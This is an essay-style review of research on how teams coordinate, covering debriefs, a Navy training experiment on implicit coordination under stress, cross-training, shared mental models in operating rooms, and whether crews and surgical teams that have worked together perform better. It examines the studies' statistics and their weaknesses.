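A checklist can turn into a formality. If the surgeon is visibly impatient, the team can confirm every item without anyone mentioning a doubt or learning anything new, and the completed form will look the same as one from a team that used the checklist to talk. Comparisons of operations with and without a checklist include both kinds of team, so a disappointing result might only show that many teams rushed through it. The problem is hard to avoid because the surgeon is at the top of the hierarchy, and the authority that lets a leader settle a plan quickly can also keep a junior nurse from saying that the plan is wrong.

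### Correcting the model afterwards

Briefings can give team members similar models, but those models are only as accurate as the information they are based on. A debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, lets the team compare what it expected with what happened.

The psychologist Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and her colleagues developed Team Dimensional Training. Rench, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerating Unit Adaptability*, describe it as a structured way of briefing and debriefing that guides a team to correct itself. It divides teamwork into information exchange (what to pass on, to whom and when), communication (how to pass it on), supporting behaviour, and leadership and followership. Using these headings helps members identify specific problems. For example, a tank crew might discover that the gunner saw a second vehicle and assumed that the commander had seen it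 too. The crew can fix that mismatch before the next mission, whereas it would learn little from concluding that it "communicated badly".

Teams don't review their own work well by default. Zaccaro and colleagues observe that successful teams often see no need to examine how they worked, while teams that have failed are more likely to do so but may look for someone to blame. They recommend that leaders admit their own mistakes early, criticise actions instead of people, and ask for members' views as well as giving their own. In a study they cite, teams whose leaders had trained in these habits discussed their teamwork more and criticised themselves more readily. Teams whose leaders encouraged this kind of reflection also performed better.

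Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled the evidence on debriefs in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants took part actively, aimed to learn rather than judge, looked at specific events, and drew on more than one source of information. Across 46 samples (total N = 2,136), those who debriefed outperformed those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

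Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement in performance. The 25 appears to be a difference in percentile points, since a gain of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. It doesn't mean that a team hits 25% more targets or makes 25% fewer errors.

The average also depends partly on three extreme results. One comes from a 2008 study by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, which found an effect of 3.81 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average team that debriefed ahead of more than 99.9% of the teams that didn't, which is hard to believe of any training method. The table shows how the estimates change without the three extreme samples, with the number of samples in each estimate in brackets.

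| Comparison | All samples | Without the three extremes |
|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 0.67 (46) | 0.54 (43) |
| Team debriefs about the team's work | 0.66 (16) | 0.45 (14) |
| Same, with team performance measured | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Same, with individual performance measured | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
| Debriefs with a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Debriefs without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |

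Tannenbaum and Cerasoli emphasise that debriefs work best when their focus matches what the researchers measure, which is the case for the figure of 1.20. Most of that advantage disappears when the extreme samples are excluded. For team debriefs, 0.45 is the safer figure, though it is still an average of very different results. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimate that the true effect lies between 0 and 0.90 in 80% of settings.

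Debriefs still look like a good use of 18 minutes. The effect was similar in studies with a separate control group and in studies that compared the same people before and after, so it is less likely to have come from better teams choosing to debrief. But many of the studies did not assign participants at random, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations.

It is less clear that debriefs work by improving shared mental models. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave that question to future research, along with whether debriefs work by improving team process or confidence. They also didn't compare teams whose next task resembled the last one with teams whose next task was new. A crew that has just corrected its model of a house fire should fight the next house fire better, but the data don't show how much the correction would help with burning magnesium. The debrief might still help with the magnesium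 fire if the crew had also learned something about how its members share information.

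## Coordinating with little talk under stress

Much of what a team learns from briefings and debriefs is who will need which information, and when. This knowledge should be most valuable when the team is too busy to talk. Researchers working for the US Navy proposed that good teams then shift from explicit to implicit coordination, and tried to train teams to do so.

### How anticipation saves effort

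In a warship's combat information center, a tactical action officer decides what to do about nearby aircraft and ships, while subordinates identify and track them. On a quiet day, the officer can ask for an aircraft's speed, wait for the answer and acknowledge it. The exchange takes three messages and interrupts at least two people, which hardly matters when only four aircraft are on the screen.

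With twenty aircraft, a team has more questions to ask, and the people who could answer them have less time. Talk also distracts anyone who overhears it. In the Navy's simulator, each team member wore a headset with the team's channel in one ear and outside communications in the other.

Good mental models can reduce this burden. A subordinate who knows that the leader can't judge an aircraft without its speed and altitude will report both as soon as they are available, so the leader doesn't have to ask and the subordinate can choose a convenient moment to speak. Some coordination needs no message. If the leader has said beforehand that the ship will warn unidentified aircraft at 25, 15 and 10 miles, the subordinate in charge of warnings can send all three without an order or a reminder.

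Implicit coordination can still involve plenty of talk, because reports that nobody requested also count as messages. The number of requests and orders should fall.

### The Navy's experiment

The Navy set up its research programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Earlier programmes had tried to give commanders more time by speeding up the processing and display of information. TADMUS also studied how stress affects decisions and whether training could counteract those effects.

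*Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) describes an experiment in which teams trained to adapt to stress improved more than a control group. Two master's theses by naval officers analyse the same data and give more of the numbers: *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) and *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995).

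The experiment involved 59 military officers and one civilian in 12 teams of five. Each team had a tactical action officer and four subordinates, and worked through simulated 25- to 30-minute missions set in the Arabian Gulf. The teams had to identify ships and aircraft, judge their intentions, and warn or engage any that posed a threat. High-stress missions had more contacts on the screen and more ambiguous information.

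After practising, every team did one low-stress and one high-stress mission. Four teams received no further training and served as the control group. Another four learned to recognise signs of stress and to adapt by anticipating each other's needs and helping overloaded colleagues. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised on two more missions. The last four received the same training, and their leaders also had to give a short assessment of the situation every three minutes, so that the others would only need to report what differed from it. Finally, all the teams did another low-stress and another high-stress mission.

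Observers rated performance and teamwork from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages that Green reports.

| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Adaptation training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Training plus leader updates | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

The trained teams improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while the control teams hardly changed. The differences were statistically significant for both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). But Green's analysis treats the 24 scores as independent when they come from only 12 teams, so the results look more certain than they are. The trained teams also had two extra practice missions. This may not have mattered much, since the control teams gained little from repeating the task, but the comparison would have been fairer if all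 the teams had had the same practice.

It is harder to tell whether the leaders' updates added anything. The teams that received them finished with the highest scores, but they had started more than a point ahead. Their scores rose by 0.83, compared with 0.72 for teams that only had training, and Green did not test whether that small difference was due to chance. The observers listened to the teams over headphones, so they could hear which leaders gave regular updates, and this may have influenced their ratings.

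The experiment provides even less evidence about stress. In Green's breakdown, teams with training alone gained more on the low-stress missions, and teams with updates gained about equally on low- and high-stress missions. This doesn't support the claim in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) that the training helped especially when stress was high. Green found no significant effect of stress on performance, and doubts that a laboratory can reproduce the stress of being at sea, where one unknown aircraft can worry a crew as much as a crowded screen.

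### Counting requests and unrequested messages

Entin and Serfaty attribute the better performance partly to more efficient use of mental models. To check whether training had improved the models, they looked for a shift towards implicit communication. Their main measure was the anticipation ratio, which is the number of messages that others send a team member unasked, divided by the number of requests that member makes. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that the others are anticipating the member's needs.

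The researchers also calculated the ratio as a proportion, dividing unrequested messages by the sum of unrequested messages and requests. For a whole team, one can use all the team's unrequested messages and requests. The first two rows of the table show an invented team that behaves as the theory predicts. The other two show Sperry's averages for seven real teams after the training stage, converted to rates per ten minutes of talk.

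| Team and conditions | Unrequested messages | Requests | Anticipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented team, calm | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Invented team, busy | 32 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Real teams, low stress | 29.5 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Real teams, high stress | 38.3 | 22.9 | 1.7 |

The invented team sends more messages when it is busy but makes fewer requests. Its ratio doubles, which is a rise from 0.67 to 0.80 when expressed as a proportion. The real teams also volunteered more information under high stress, but their requests increased faster, so the ratio fell.

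The ratio also fell during the high-stress missions, when it was expected to rise. Each mission became busier after 11 minutes and stayed busy from minute 17 until the end. Across these three periods, the average ratio rose from 1.67 to 2.00 and then 2.29 in low-stress missions, but fell from 2.09 to 1.63 and then 1.45 in high-stress ones. If teams were shifting to implicit coordination as pressure built, this measure did not detect it.

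Sperry mainly wanted to know how the four best-rated teams differed from the three worst-rated. The best teams had a somewhat higher ratio, 1.97 against 1.65, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). They volunteered more information, made about as many requests as the worst teams, and talked more overall, with 7.7 messages a minute against 6.3.

Most of the extra talk came from the leaders. Sperry ignored which training each team had received, but the group whose leaders gave regular updates had the highest average performance, so some of the difference may come from the instruction to speak every three minutes.

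One result does fit the theory well. Subordinates in the worst teams asked each other to take actions 0.45 times a minute, compared with 0.17 in the best teams. Sperry suggests that those in the worst teams had to keep reminding each other of the leader's initial orders, such as sending warnings at set distances. However, he tested more than 50 communication measures on only seven teams, so a few differences would probably appear by chance.

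The ratio can also be high for the wrong reason, because a leader who doesn't realise that anything is missing will ask few questions. For information passing from subordinates to their leader, the worst teams scored 3.42 and the best only 1.69. Subordinates in the best teams volunteered at least as much information, but their leaders asked for it more than twice as often. Sperry suspects that these leaders had a better idea of what they needed to know, though he had no record of how useful each question was.

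### Trauma teams in Norway

Researchers later used the Navy's observation methods in hospitals. *Teamwork skills, shared mental models, and performance in simulated trauma teams* (Westli, Johnsen and colleagues, 2010) studied videos of 27 Norwegian teams (139 members) treating simulated patients. A typical team had a surgeon as leader, an anaesthesiologist, two nurses and a radiographer. The teams worked in their own hospitals with their usual equipment.

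Two clinicians rated how well each team managed the patient, once as an overall grade and once as the sum of five scores for tasks such as securing the airway and controlling bleeding. Three psychologists counted team members' behaviours, using one checklist from anaesthesia and another from anti-air warfare teams. Westli and colleagues treated some items, such as giving information or help before anyone asked, as signs of a shared mental model.

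The table shows the four behaviours that differed significantly between better and worse teams, in times per minute.

| Behaviour | Rating used to divide the teams | Better teams | Worse teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information unasked | Overall grade | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| Exchanging information | Overall grade | 2.78 | 2.11 |
| Supporting teammates | Sum of five scores | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Communicating the situation poorly | Sum of five scores | 0.35 | 0.63 |

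Better and worse teams did not differ significantly in how often they coordinated activities, used authority, monitored each other's abilities, took initiative or gave help before anyone asked. Good communication about the situation didn't separate them either, according to the results table. (The text says that it did, but the table marks the difference for poor communication.)

The clearest finding, which agrees with the Navy's theory, is that better teams gave more information unasked. This behaviour explained 23% of the variance in one of the clinicians' two ratings. The two ratings correlated at 0.90, so one would expect them to give similar results, but none of the four behaviours differed significantly between better and worse teams on both ratings.

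The results table also contains errors. For example, the same 27 teams average about 1.8 acts of initiative a minute when grouped by overall grade, but about 0.4 when grouped by the other rating. The figures for the four behaviours above are consistent across the two groupings.

The result for support fits the theory poorly, because the checklist counts anticipating what colleagues will need as good support. Westli and colleagues suggest that members often step in because someone is overloaded, so frequent support may be a sign of trouble. Similarly, a team that is coping well may have more time to volunteer information, and Westli and colleagues accept that good performance could cause good teamwork.

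They also conclude that signs of shared mental models predicted performance better than general teamwork skills did. This is hard to accept because the two lists overlap so much. For example, giving updates on the situation is listed as a teamwork skill in one and as a sign of a shared mental model in the other.

### When silence fails

Team members can learn from a request what the person asking is thinking about. Suppose a leader stops worrying about aircraft and starts worrying about fast boats. If the leader asks for a boat's position, the subordinates learn that priorities have changed. If they rely on anticipating what the leader wants, they may keep sending aircraft altitudes that nobody needs, because fewer requests give them fewer chances to learn that their model is out of date.

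Silence can also hide a wrong expectation. A leader who hears nothing about an aircraft may assume that a subordinate has checked it and found it harmless, when the subordinate hasn't noticed it. Regular updates from the leader could make this worse if the others keep quiet whenever they are unsure. Green therefore recommends training subordinates to speak up when they disagree, since one of them may have critical information that the leader lacks. In an earlier experiment that Sperry describes, updates from the leader reduced explicit coordination but increased errors.

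In a situation that is new to everyone, team members may be able to anticipate little. Members of a fire crew facing burning magnesium for the first time have to tell each other what they see and agree on what to do, even though talking takes as much time and attention as before.

Some evidence suggests that good teams do talk more explicitly when a situation becomes unclear. In the Navy's experiment, most of the ambiguous problems began to develop after the first 11 minutes. Subordinates in the best teams then asked each other for information more often, while those in the worst teams asked less often. Between low-stress and high-stress missions, subordinates in the best teams increased their talk with each other by about 40%, compared with 8% in the worst teams, where they mostly turned to their leader instead. These last differences were not statistically significant. The tank platoon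 experiment similarly found that communication mattered more in novel environments.

None of this shows that teams start talking because they notice their models have failed. The Navy's missions were ambiguous but familiar in kind, and a busier screen gives people more to ask about even if their models are accurate. Research on how teams shift between ordered and disordered coordination examines the moment of disruption more directly.

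An observer also can't tell from silence alone whether a team is coordinating. Members may say little because they understand each other, or because they are overloaded, afraid to interrupt or unaware of a problem. Sperry recalls that Navy teams received hardly any training in how to communicate beyond the instruction not to "clutter the communication network with unnecessary chatter". A team could follow that instruction without its members anticipating each other's needs.

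A good way to find out why a team says little under stress would be to pause a simulation without warning and ask each member what is happening, what the others know and what they will do next. If the answers agree with each other and with the facts, the team probably had little need to talk. This would be a better test than counting messages, which can't explain the silence, or analysing transcripts for mismatched beliefs, which only works if people say enough to reveal them.

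## Training people in each other's roles

Team members have to know what their colleagues' jobs demand in order to volunteer information at the right moment. Cross-training aims to teach this, which is called interpositional knowledge, by giving each member some training in the other members' roles. The bomber crews' exam tested this knowledge in 1952.

Manufacturers use the term "cross-training" a little differently, to mean preparing workers to replace each other. UC San Diego's *cross training*, a guide to the literature, describes simulations of how different cross-training policies affect how fast work flows through factory teams and how evenly it spreads. Research on team coordination focuses instead on helping members predict each other, which they can learn to do without being able to do each other's jobs.

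### Being told, watching and doing

Researchers distinguish three depths of cross-training. In positional clarification, members hear or read about what the others do. In positional modelling, they watch the others work. In positional rotation, they do the others' jobs for a while.

In a fire crew, clarification could mean explaining to the other firefighters that the pump operator starts with water from the engine's own tank and must connect a hydrant before the tank runs dry. Firefighters who watch a drill also see when the operator switches to the hydrant and how busy the switch keeps the operator. Those who run the pump themselves learn how little the operator can tell from outside about what the crew is doing inside the building.

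A firefighter who knows all this can wait to request another hose until the hydrant is connected. If the operator is slow to answer the radio, the firefighter can guess that the changeover has gone wrong and that this is a bad time to call again. A crew member with free hands can carry the supply hose to the hydrant without being asked. Helping like this probably requires deeper training than timing requests and calls well, because the helper has to be able to do part of the job.

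### What the experiments found

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to four conditions, with or without cross-training and with a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers had expected the benefit to depend on workload but found no sign that it did.

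Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) tested cross-training again in *The impact of cross-training and work-load on team functioning*, using positional rotation with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. The cross-trained teams gained more interpositional knowledge than the other teams, but this time cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. That fits the theory of implicit coordination well, since team members with time to spare can ask each other for what they need.

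Neither experiment was large enough to establish whether the benefit of cross-training depends on workload. A team needs at least two people, so Volpe and colleagues had at most 40 teams, or about ten in each condition. With ten teams per condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit between high and low workload only if that difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. Few training methods have effects that large, let alone differences between effects. The null result in 1996 is therefore weak evidence that the benefit is the same at both workloads, and the positive result in 1998 needs to be replicated with more teams.

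Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, compared different depths of cross-training in two experiments using computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49. In both, cross-training gave members more similar models of how the team interacts. Teams with more similar models performed better, and better coordination accounted for the link. The results were inconsistent on how deep the training must be to make members' models more alike.

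The smaller experiment is probably the one in Sabella's (2000) dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, which also had 45 teams. In teams of three, 135 psychology students flew missions on a helicopter simulator, and the cross-training consisted of clarification or modelling. Cross-training made the teams' mental models more similar and more accurate. Only accuracy predicted how well the teams coordinated, and neither predicted how often or how well members backed each other up. Cross-training helped no more in complex environments than in simple ones.

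These details don't fit the theory well. If only accuracy matters, cross-training may work simply by making each member better informed, as the briefings in the tank platoon experiment may have done. The backup result is also a problem, because backup is one of the main reasons to teach people each other's jobs. Backup improved performance in Sabella's teams, but something other than their mental models seems to have determined who gave it.

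In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000) tested whether a quicker version of cross-training would be enough. They compared full cross-training with a "conceptual" version, which taught only knowledge about teamwork, and with two control conditions. Three-person teams then flew two simulated helicopter missions. Teams given full cross-training knew more about the other roles than teams in any other condition, but the evidence that they performed better was weak. The conceptual version had very little effect.

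Knowledge of the other roles did correlate with performance. An experiment with few teams can easily show a large gain in knowledge and miss the smaller gain in performance that follows from it. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and Kiekel, 2003) reports the same pattern of knowledge in 36 teams. This is probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. If it is the same, each condition had only about nine teams.

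Organisations have little evidence to help them decide how deeply to train people in each other's roles. Full training seems to teach more than a short conceptual course, but none of these experiments clearly shows that doing a colleague's job improves team performance more than hearing about it or watching it.

Cross-training can also fail to teach people their teammates' roles. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor compared rotation and clarification with training in one's own role alone, and found no effect on performance or on interpositional knowledge (knowledge of teammates' roles), though cross-training did affect transactive memory. Pryor suggests that members may have had too much information to absorb, or that the training was too weak. The experiment can't show whether interpositional knowledge helps virtual teams, because the training didn't increase it.

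Other kinds of team training may be a better use of time than cross-training. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007) is a meta-analysis of cross-training, guided self-correction of the kind used in debriefs, and coordination and adaptation training like the Navy's. It found that team training as a whole had a small-to-moderate effect on performance, and that coordination and adaptation training contributed most. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared cross-training with training that includes planned disruptions.

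### Who is responsible in the operating room

Students in these experiments learn roles that the experimenters invented, so every role has a definite list of duties. Real professions are less tidy.

Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, studied 20 surgical teams from two hospitals in Auckland. Each had two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician, all of whom worked together from time to time. The teams carried out two simulated emergency abdominal operations, one for a stab wound and one for a perforated organ. Before each operation, members worked alone at a computer and sorted 20 cards, each naming a task. They put the tasks in order and chose which of three subteams (surgery, nursing or anaesthesia) was mainly responsible for making sure each one happened.

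For order, a pair of people's score on a task is 1 minus d/19, where d is the difference between the positions they gave the task and 19 is the largest difference possible. Two people who put a task fourth and eighth would score 1 − 4/19, or 79%. For responsibility, a pair scores 1 if they chose the same subteam and 0 if they didn't. The teams averaged 87% on order and 70% on responsibility. On half of the tasks, agreement about responsibility averaged only 51%.

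The difference between 87% on order and 70% on responsibility is partly an effect of the scoring. People who shuffled the cards at random would score about 65% on order, because two random positions out of 20 are 6.65 apart on average. People who picked subteams at random would agree 33% of the time. Measured from these baselines, the teams got about 63% of the way to full agreement on order and 55% of the way on responsibility, which is a smaller difference.

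Agreement on when to inform the intensive care unit about the patient with the stab wound was 57%, which is worse than random shuffling would produce. Most surgeons put this task at the start of the operation, while most of the nurses and anaesthesia staff put it in the second half.

The next table gives the percentage of each subteam's members who named their own subteam as mainly responsible, averaged over both operations. If everyone agreed, each row would have one figure of 100 and two of 0.

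| Task | Anaesthesia | Surgery | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the incision | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ensure antibiotics | 95 | 47 | 6 |
| Check the patient's position | 53 | 90 | 58 |
| Insert the urinary catheter | 0 | 86 | 73 |
| Check that drains are on | 0 | 77 | 73 |
| Brief the recovery staff | 71 | 10 | 66 |
| Confirm blood loss | 63 | 44 | 29 |

For the stab wound, the three subteams' claims added up to about 29 for only 20 tasks, so some tasks were claimed more than once. This overlap could be harmless, or even useful, if two people both check that the drains are on. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues point out that each person can also leave the task to the other. The cards allowed only one answer, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from people who regard a task as shared. The researchers didn't test whether teams that disagreed more performed worse.

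Members of the same profession also disagreed. The two nurses in a team named the same subteam for confirming blood loss 37% of the time in one operation and 35% in the other, little better than chance. This is a problem for cross-training, which assumes that people in a role agree on what it includes. A surgeon who shadowed one nurse would learn that nurse's view of the job, and might then wrongly predict what the next nurse would do.

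### What each profession knows of the others

*Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams* (Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 survey that asked 106 people at three Dutch hospitals about the training and daily work of four professions. Operation assistants help the surgeon or fetch what the team needs during surgery. Anaesthesia assistants work under an anaesthesiologist, who supervises two operating rooms at once. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

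| Questions about | Operation assistants | Anaesthesia assistants | Surgeons | Anaesthesiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation assistants | 92 | 91 | 71 | 77 |
| Anaesthesia assistants | 82 | 89 | 65 | 78 |
| Surgeons | 83 | 88 | 94 | 91 |
| Anaesthesiologists | 66 | 75 | 76 | 91 |

Everyone knew the surgeons' work fairly well, but the surgeons scored lowest on knowledge of the work done by both groups of assistants. One would expect this in a hierarchy where everyone watches the person at the top. But only 11 surgeons took part, and they came from several specialties. The anaesthesiologists' work was the least well known, perhaps because they divide their time between two rooms.

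These scores may well be too high, because about a fifth of the people who received the questionnaire completed it, and they were presumably more interested in teamwork than the rest. The questions also covered facts such as how long a colleague's training lasts, which someone can know without knowing when an anaesthesia assistant is too busy to answer a question.

Verhoeff and colleagues also had the participants rank the professions by their responsibility for 23 tasks. The participants largely agreed on tasks with a clear definition or protocol, such as handling surgical instruments. They disagreed about cancelling operations, using the machine that returns a patient's lost blood, and positioning the patient, which also had the lowest agreement on responsibility in Auckland. Teaching everyone more about each other's professions might not help much with these tasks, because a hospital that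 has never decided who is responsible for positioning the patient has to decide that first.

### The price of learning another job

Learning a colleague's job takes time away from practicing one's own. If three team members divide a fixed amount of training equally between three positions, each gets only a third as much practice in their own position as a specialist would. The team will probably learn more slowly, and may still be behind a team of specialists when the training ends. But it should have the advantage if someone is injured and the others have to change places at short notice.

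Cross-training takes longer when the roles are harder to learn. A firefighter can learn to run a pump in a reasonable time, but a Dutch surgeon trains for five or six years and can't take over an anaesthesiologist's role for an afternoon. A simulator would let the surgeon try the role without endangering a patient, but it would probably teach more about how demanding the job feels than about what an anaesthesiologist is thinking. Highly specialised teams must therefore rely mostly on clarification and modelling. Sabella's results for these methods are encouraging, but the conceptual course that Cooke and colleagues tested had very little effect.

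Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues suggest a quicker approach, which is to show team members where their answers differ before an operation so that they can settle who will do what. Sorting the cards took 11 to 13 minutes on average, and the team would only need to discuss the tasks on which its members disagreed. The researchers haven't tested whether this improves an operation. The method also covers only the tasks that someone thought to put on a card. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the team has to assign jobs on the spot, and Verhoeff and colleagues note that knowing an anaesthesia assistant's capabilities can then save minutes.

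## Whether having worked together helps

Cross-training teaches people what a role involves, but not how a particular colleague fills it. People usually learn that by working together repeatedly. Researchers have looked for the benefits of this experience in cockpits and operating rooms, where records often show who worked together and what the outcome was.

A nurse who has often assisted the same surgeon may know which instrument the surgeon will want next, and that the surgeon goes quiet when worried. The surgeon should therefore need to make fewer requests. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* cites research in which familiar teams had to repeat or clarify fewer requests, and less familiar teams had more interruptions.

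Familiarity should also help people catch errors, because someone who knows how a captain normally flies an approach will notice sooner when he does something else. It may also make speaking up easier, since a first officer who has seen the captain take a correction well has less to fear from offering another, although one who has seen him lose his temper may have learned to keep quiet.

### Accidents on the first day together

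In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had cited the crew's performance. It wanted to know how many of the captains and first officers had only just started flying together. Some accidents would happen to new pairs by chance, so the Board also needed to know what share of all flights new pairs made. If pilots stay together for *n* flights on average, about 1/*n* of flights are a pair's first, so the Board asked four airlines how long their pairings lasted.

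The last row of the table is a deliberately harsh check based on the assumption that every accident with missing data happened to a crew that had already flown together.

| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with data | 7 of 16 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Base rate at the airlines | 2.8% to 10.5% | 6.8% to 30.3% |
| Harsh check | 7 of 37 (19%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |

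If 10.5% of flights are first flights and 44% of accidents happen on them, a first flight is more than six times as risky as a later one. Under the harsh check it is still about twice as risky, but the excess risk on first days disappears at the highest base rate. Investigators may well have recorded a crew's history more often when they suspected it mattered, so the true risk is probably between the estimates with and without this check.

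The base rates are also uncertain. They come from one month in 1993, after all the accidents had happened, and only two of the airlines could supply rates for days. Inexperience may also explain part of the excess. Of the 32 first officers whose time in the job was known, 17 were in their first year in that position at the airline, and newcomers may change captains more often.

Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, repeated the exercise for 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Of the 46 with data, 25 (54%) happened on the first day of the crew's current pairing. Of the 24 for which they could tell whether the pilots had ever flown together before, 11 (46%) involved a first pairing. (Their conclusion gives this second figure as 54%, which is the share that *had* flown together before.)

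Boss and colleagues conclude that accident rates are higher when crew members are less familiar with each other, but they have no base rate for comparison. If pairings lasted a little under two days on average, chance alone would produce the 54%.

Their study does allow a better test, because it includes accidents in which investigators did not blame the pilots. If unfamiliarity causes accidents by making crews coordinate badly, new pairs should be more common in the accidents that pilots helped to cause than in the others. Boss and colleagues found no significant difference for first days (p = 0.92) or first pairings (p = 0.48). This result doesn't support the theory, but with only 16 accidents not blamed on the pilots, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

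### Tired crews and fixed crews

Simulators avoid the problem of base rates. *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) describes a NASA experiment originally designed to study fatigue. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic simulated flight with an unexpected mechanical fault that raised their workload. Half flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of frequent short flights, and the other half flew it after at least three days off.

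An expert observer rated the tired crews' performance significantly higher than the rested crews' on several aspects of safety, and the tired crews also talked more. According to a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, NASA's researchers later decided that this shouldn't have surprised them, because most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while the rested pilots usually had no recent experience with each other. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that having recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue.

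This evidence is suggestive, but the tired pilots had also just had three days of flying practice, which might help anyone deal with a fault. Most of the tired crews had worked together and most of the rested crews had not, so only the few exceptions among the 20 crews could separate the effect of having worked together from the effect of having just flown for three days.

The familiar crews talked more, even though a simple version of the theory of implicit coordination would predict that people who know each other need fewer words. The best Navy teams also talked more than the worst, so perhaps familiarity mainly makes people more willing to volunteer what they notice.

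By contrast, a US Air Force experiment with tanker aircraft crews found no benefit from having worked together. Nine fixed crews and eight crews formed for the occasion flew the same simulated mission, which included an in-flight emergency. The fixed crews made more minor errors (4.4 per mission, compared with 2.6), and the two groups did not differ in major errors or in observers' ratings of their teamwork. The researchers suggest that performance may decline once people become too familiar, presumably because they stop checking each other.

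Both results could be true if a few days together bring most of the benefit and complacency takes longer to set in. But with 20 crews in one experiment and 17 in the other, chance is also a reasonable explanation for the disagreement.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Studies of surgery can use far larger samples. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used records of every heart bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Many of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital, while the nurses, technicians and other staff usually worked at only one. Huckman and Pisano could therefore compare the same surgeon at different hospitals at about the same time, rather than at different stages of a career.

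A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where the surgeon had operated more often, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. How often the surgeon had operated at other hospitals made no significant difference.

*Economics 2.0*, a Healthcare Economist blog post on a book's summary of the study, reports that mortality fell by 0.018 percentage points for each extra operation at the same hospital and by 0.001 points for each one elsewhere. If the effect is linear, ten more operations at a hospital would prevent about one death in 550 patients. Mortality after bypass surgery in Pennsylvania was 3.9% in 1990 and 2.4% in 2000, so the gain is modest but worthwhile.

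It isn't clear that the gain comes from knowing the team. Huckman and Pisano point out that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients has influence there and may be able to insist on the best anaesthesiologist and nurses. The published version of their study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), reports preliminary evidence for familiarity instead, but this means familiarity with all of the hospital's assets, including its equipment. Surgeons may also choose to operate more often where their patients do well, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

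### Repeated pairings in the operating room

Other researchers count how often particular people have operated together. Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) found that joint-replacement teams at a teaching hospital finished sooner when their members had worked together more, after adjusting for each person's own experience. The adjustment is needed because a surgeon who keeps operating with the same colleagues also gains individual experience. The article on robot-assisted surgery cites a study in which operations took 40 minutes less when the surgeon had done at least 40 with the same team than when they had never worked together.

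*Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* cites Stecher and Ketcham (2023), who found that shared experience raised productivity and cut costs without reducing clinical quality. This finding doesn't show that patients did better.

Stelzl and colleagues provide more direct evidence about patients. In 8,546 operations across 14 departments, they found that complications fell markedly over a surgeon and assistant's first 15 operations together, then levelled off. In a letter, *Comment on “The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant”*, Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) praise the study's adjustments but stress that an observational design cannot establish cause. *Cultural differences in attitudes towards surgical site infections* cites a similar finding for surgeons and anaesthetists in digestive surgery, also from past records.

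Hospital scheduling is the most worrying confounder. Planned daytime operations can go to people who usually work together, while a patient who arrives bleeding at three in the morning is treated by whoever is on duty. The unfamiliar team is then treating a sicker patient on less sleep. Researchers can adjust for urgency and illness as far as the records describe them, but records rarely capture everything that made a case difficult.

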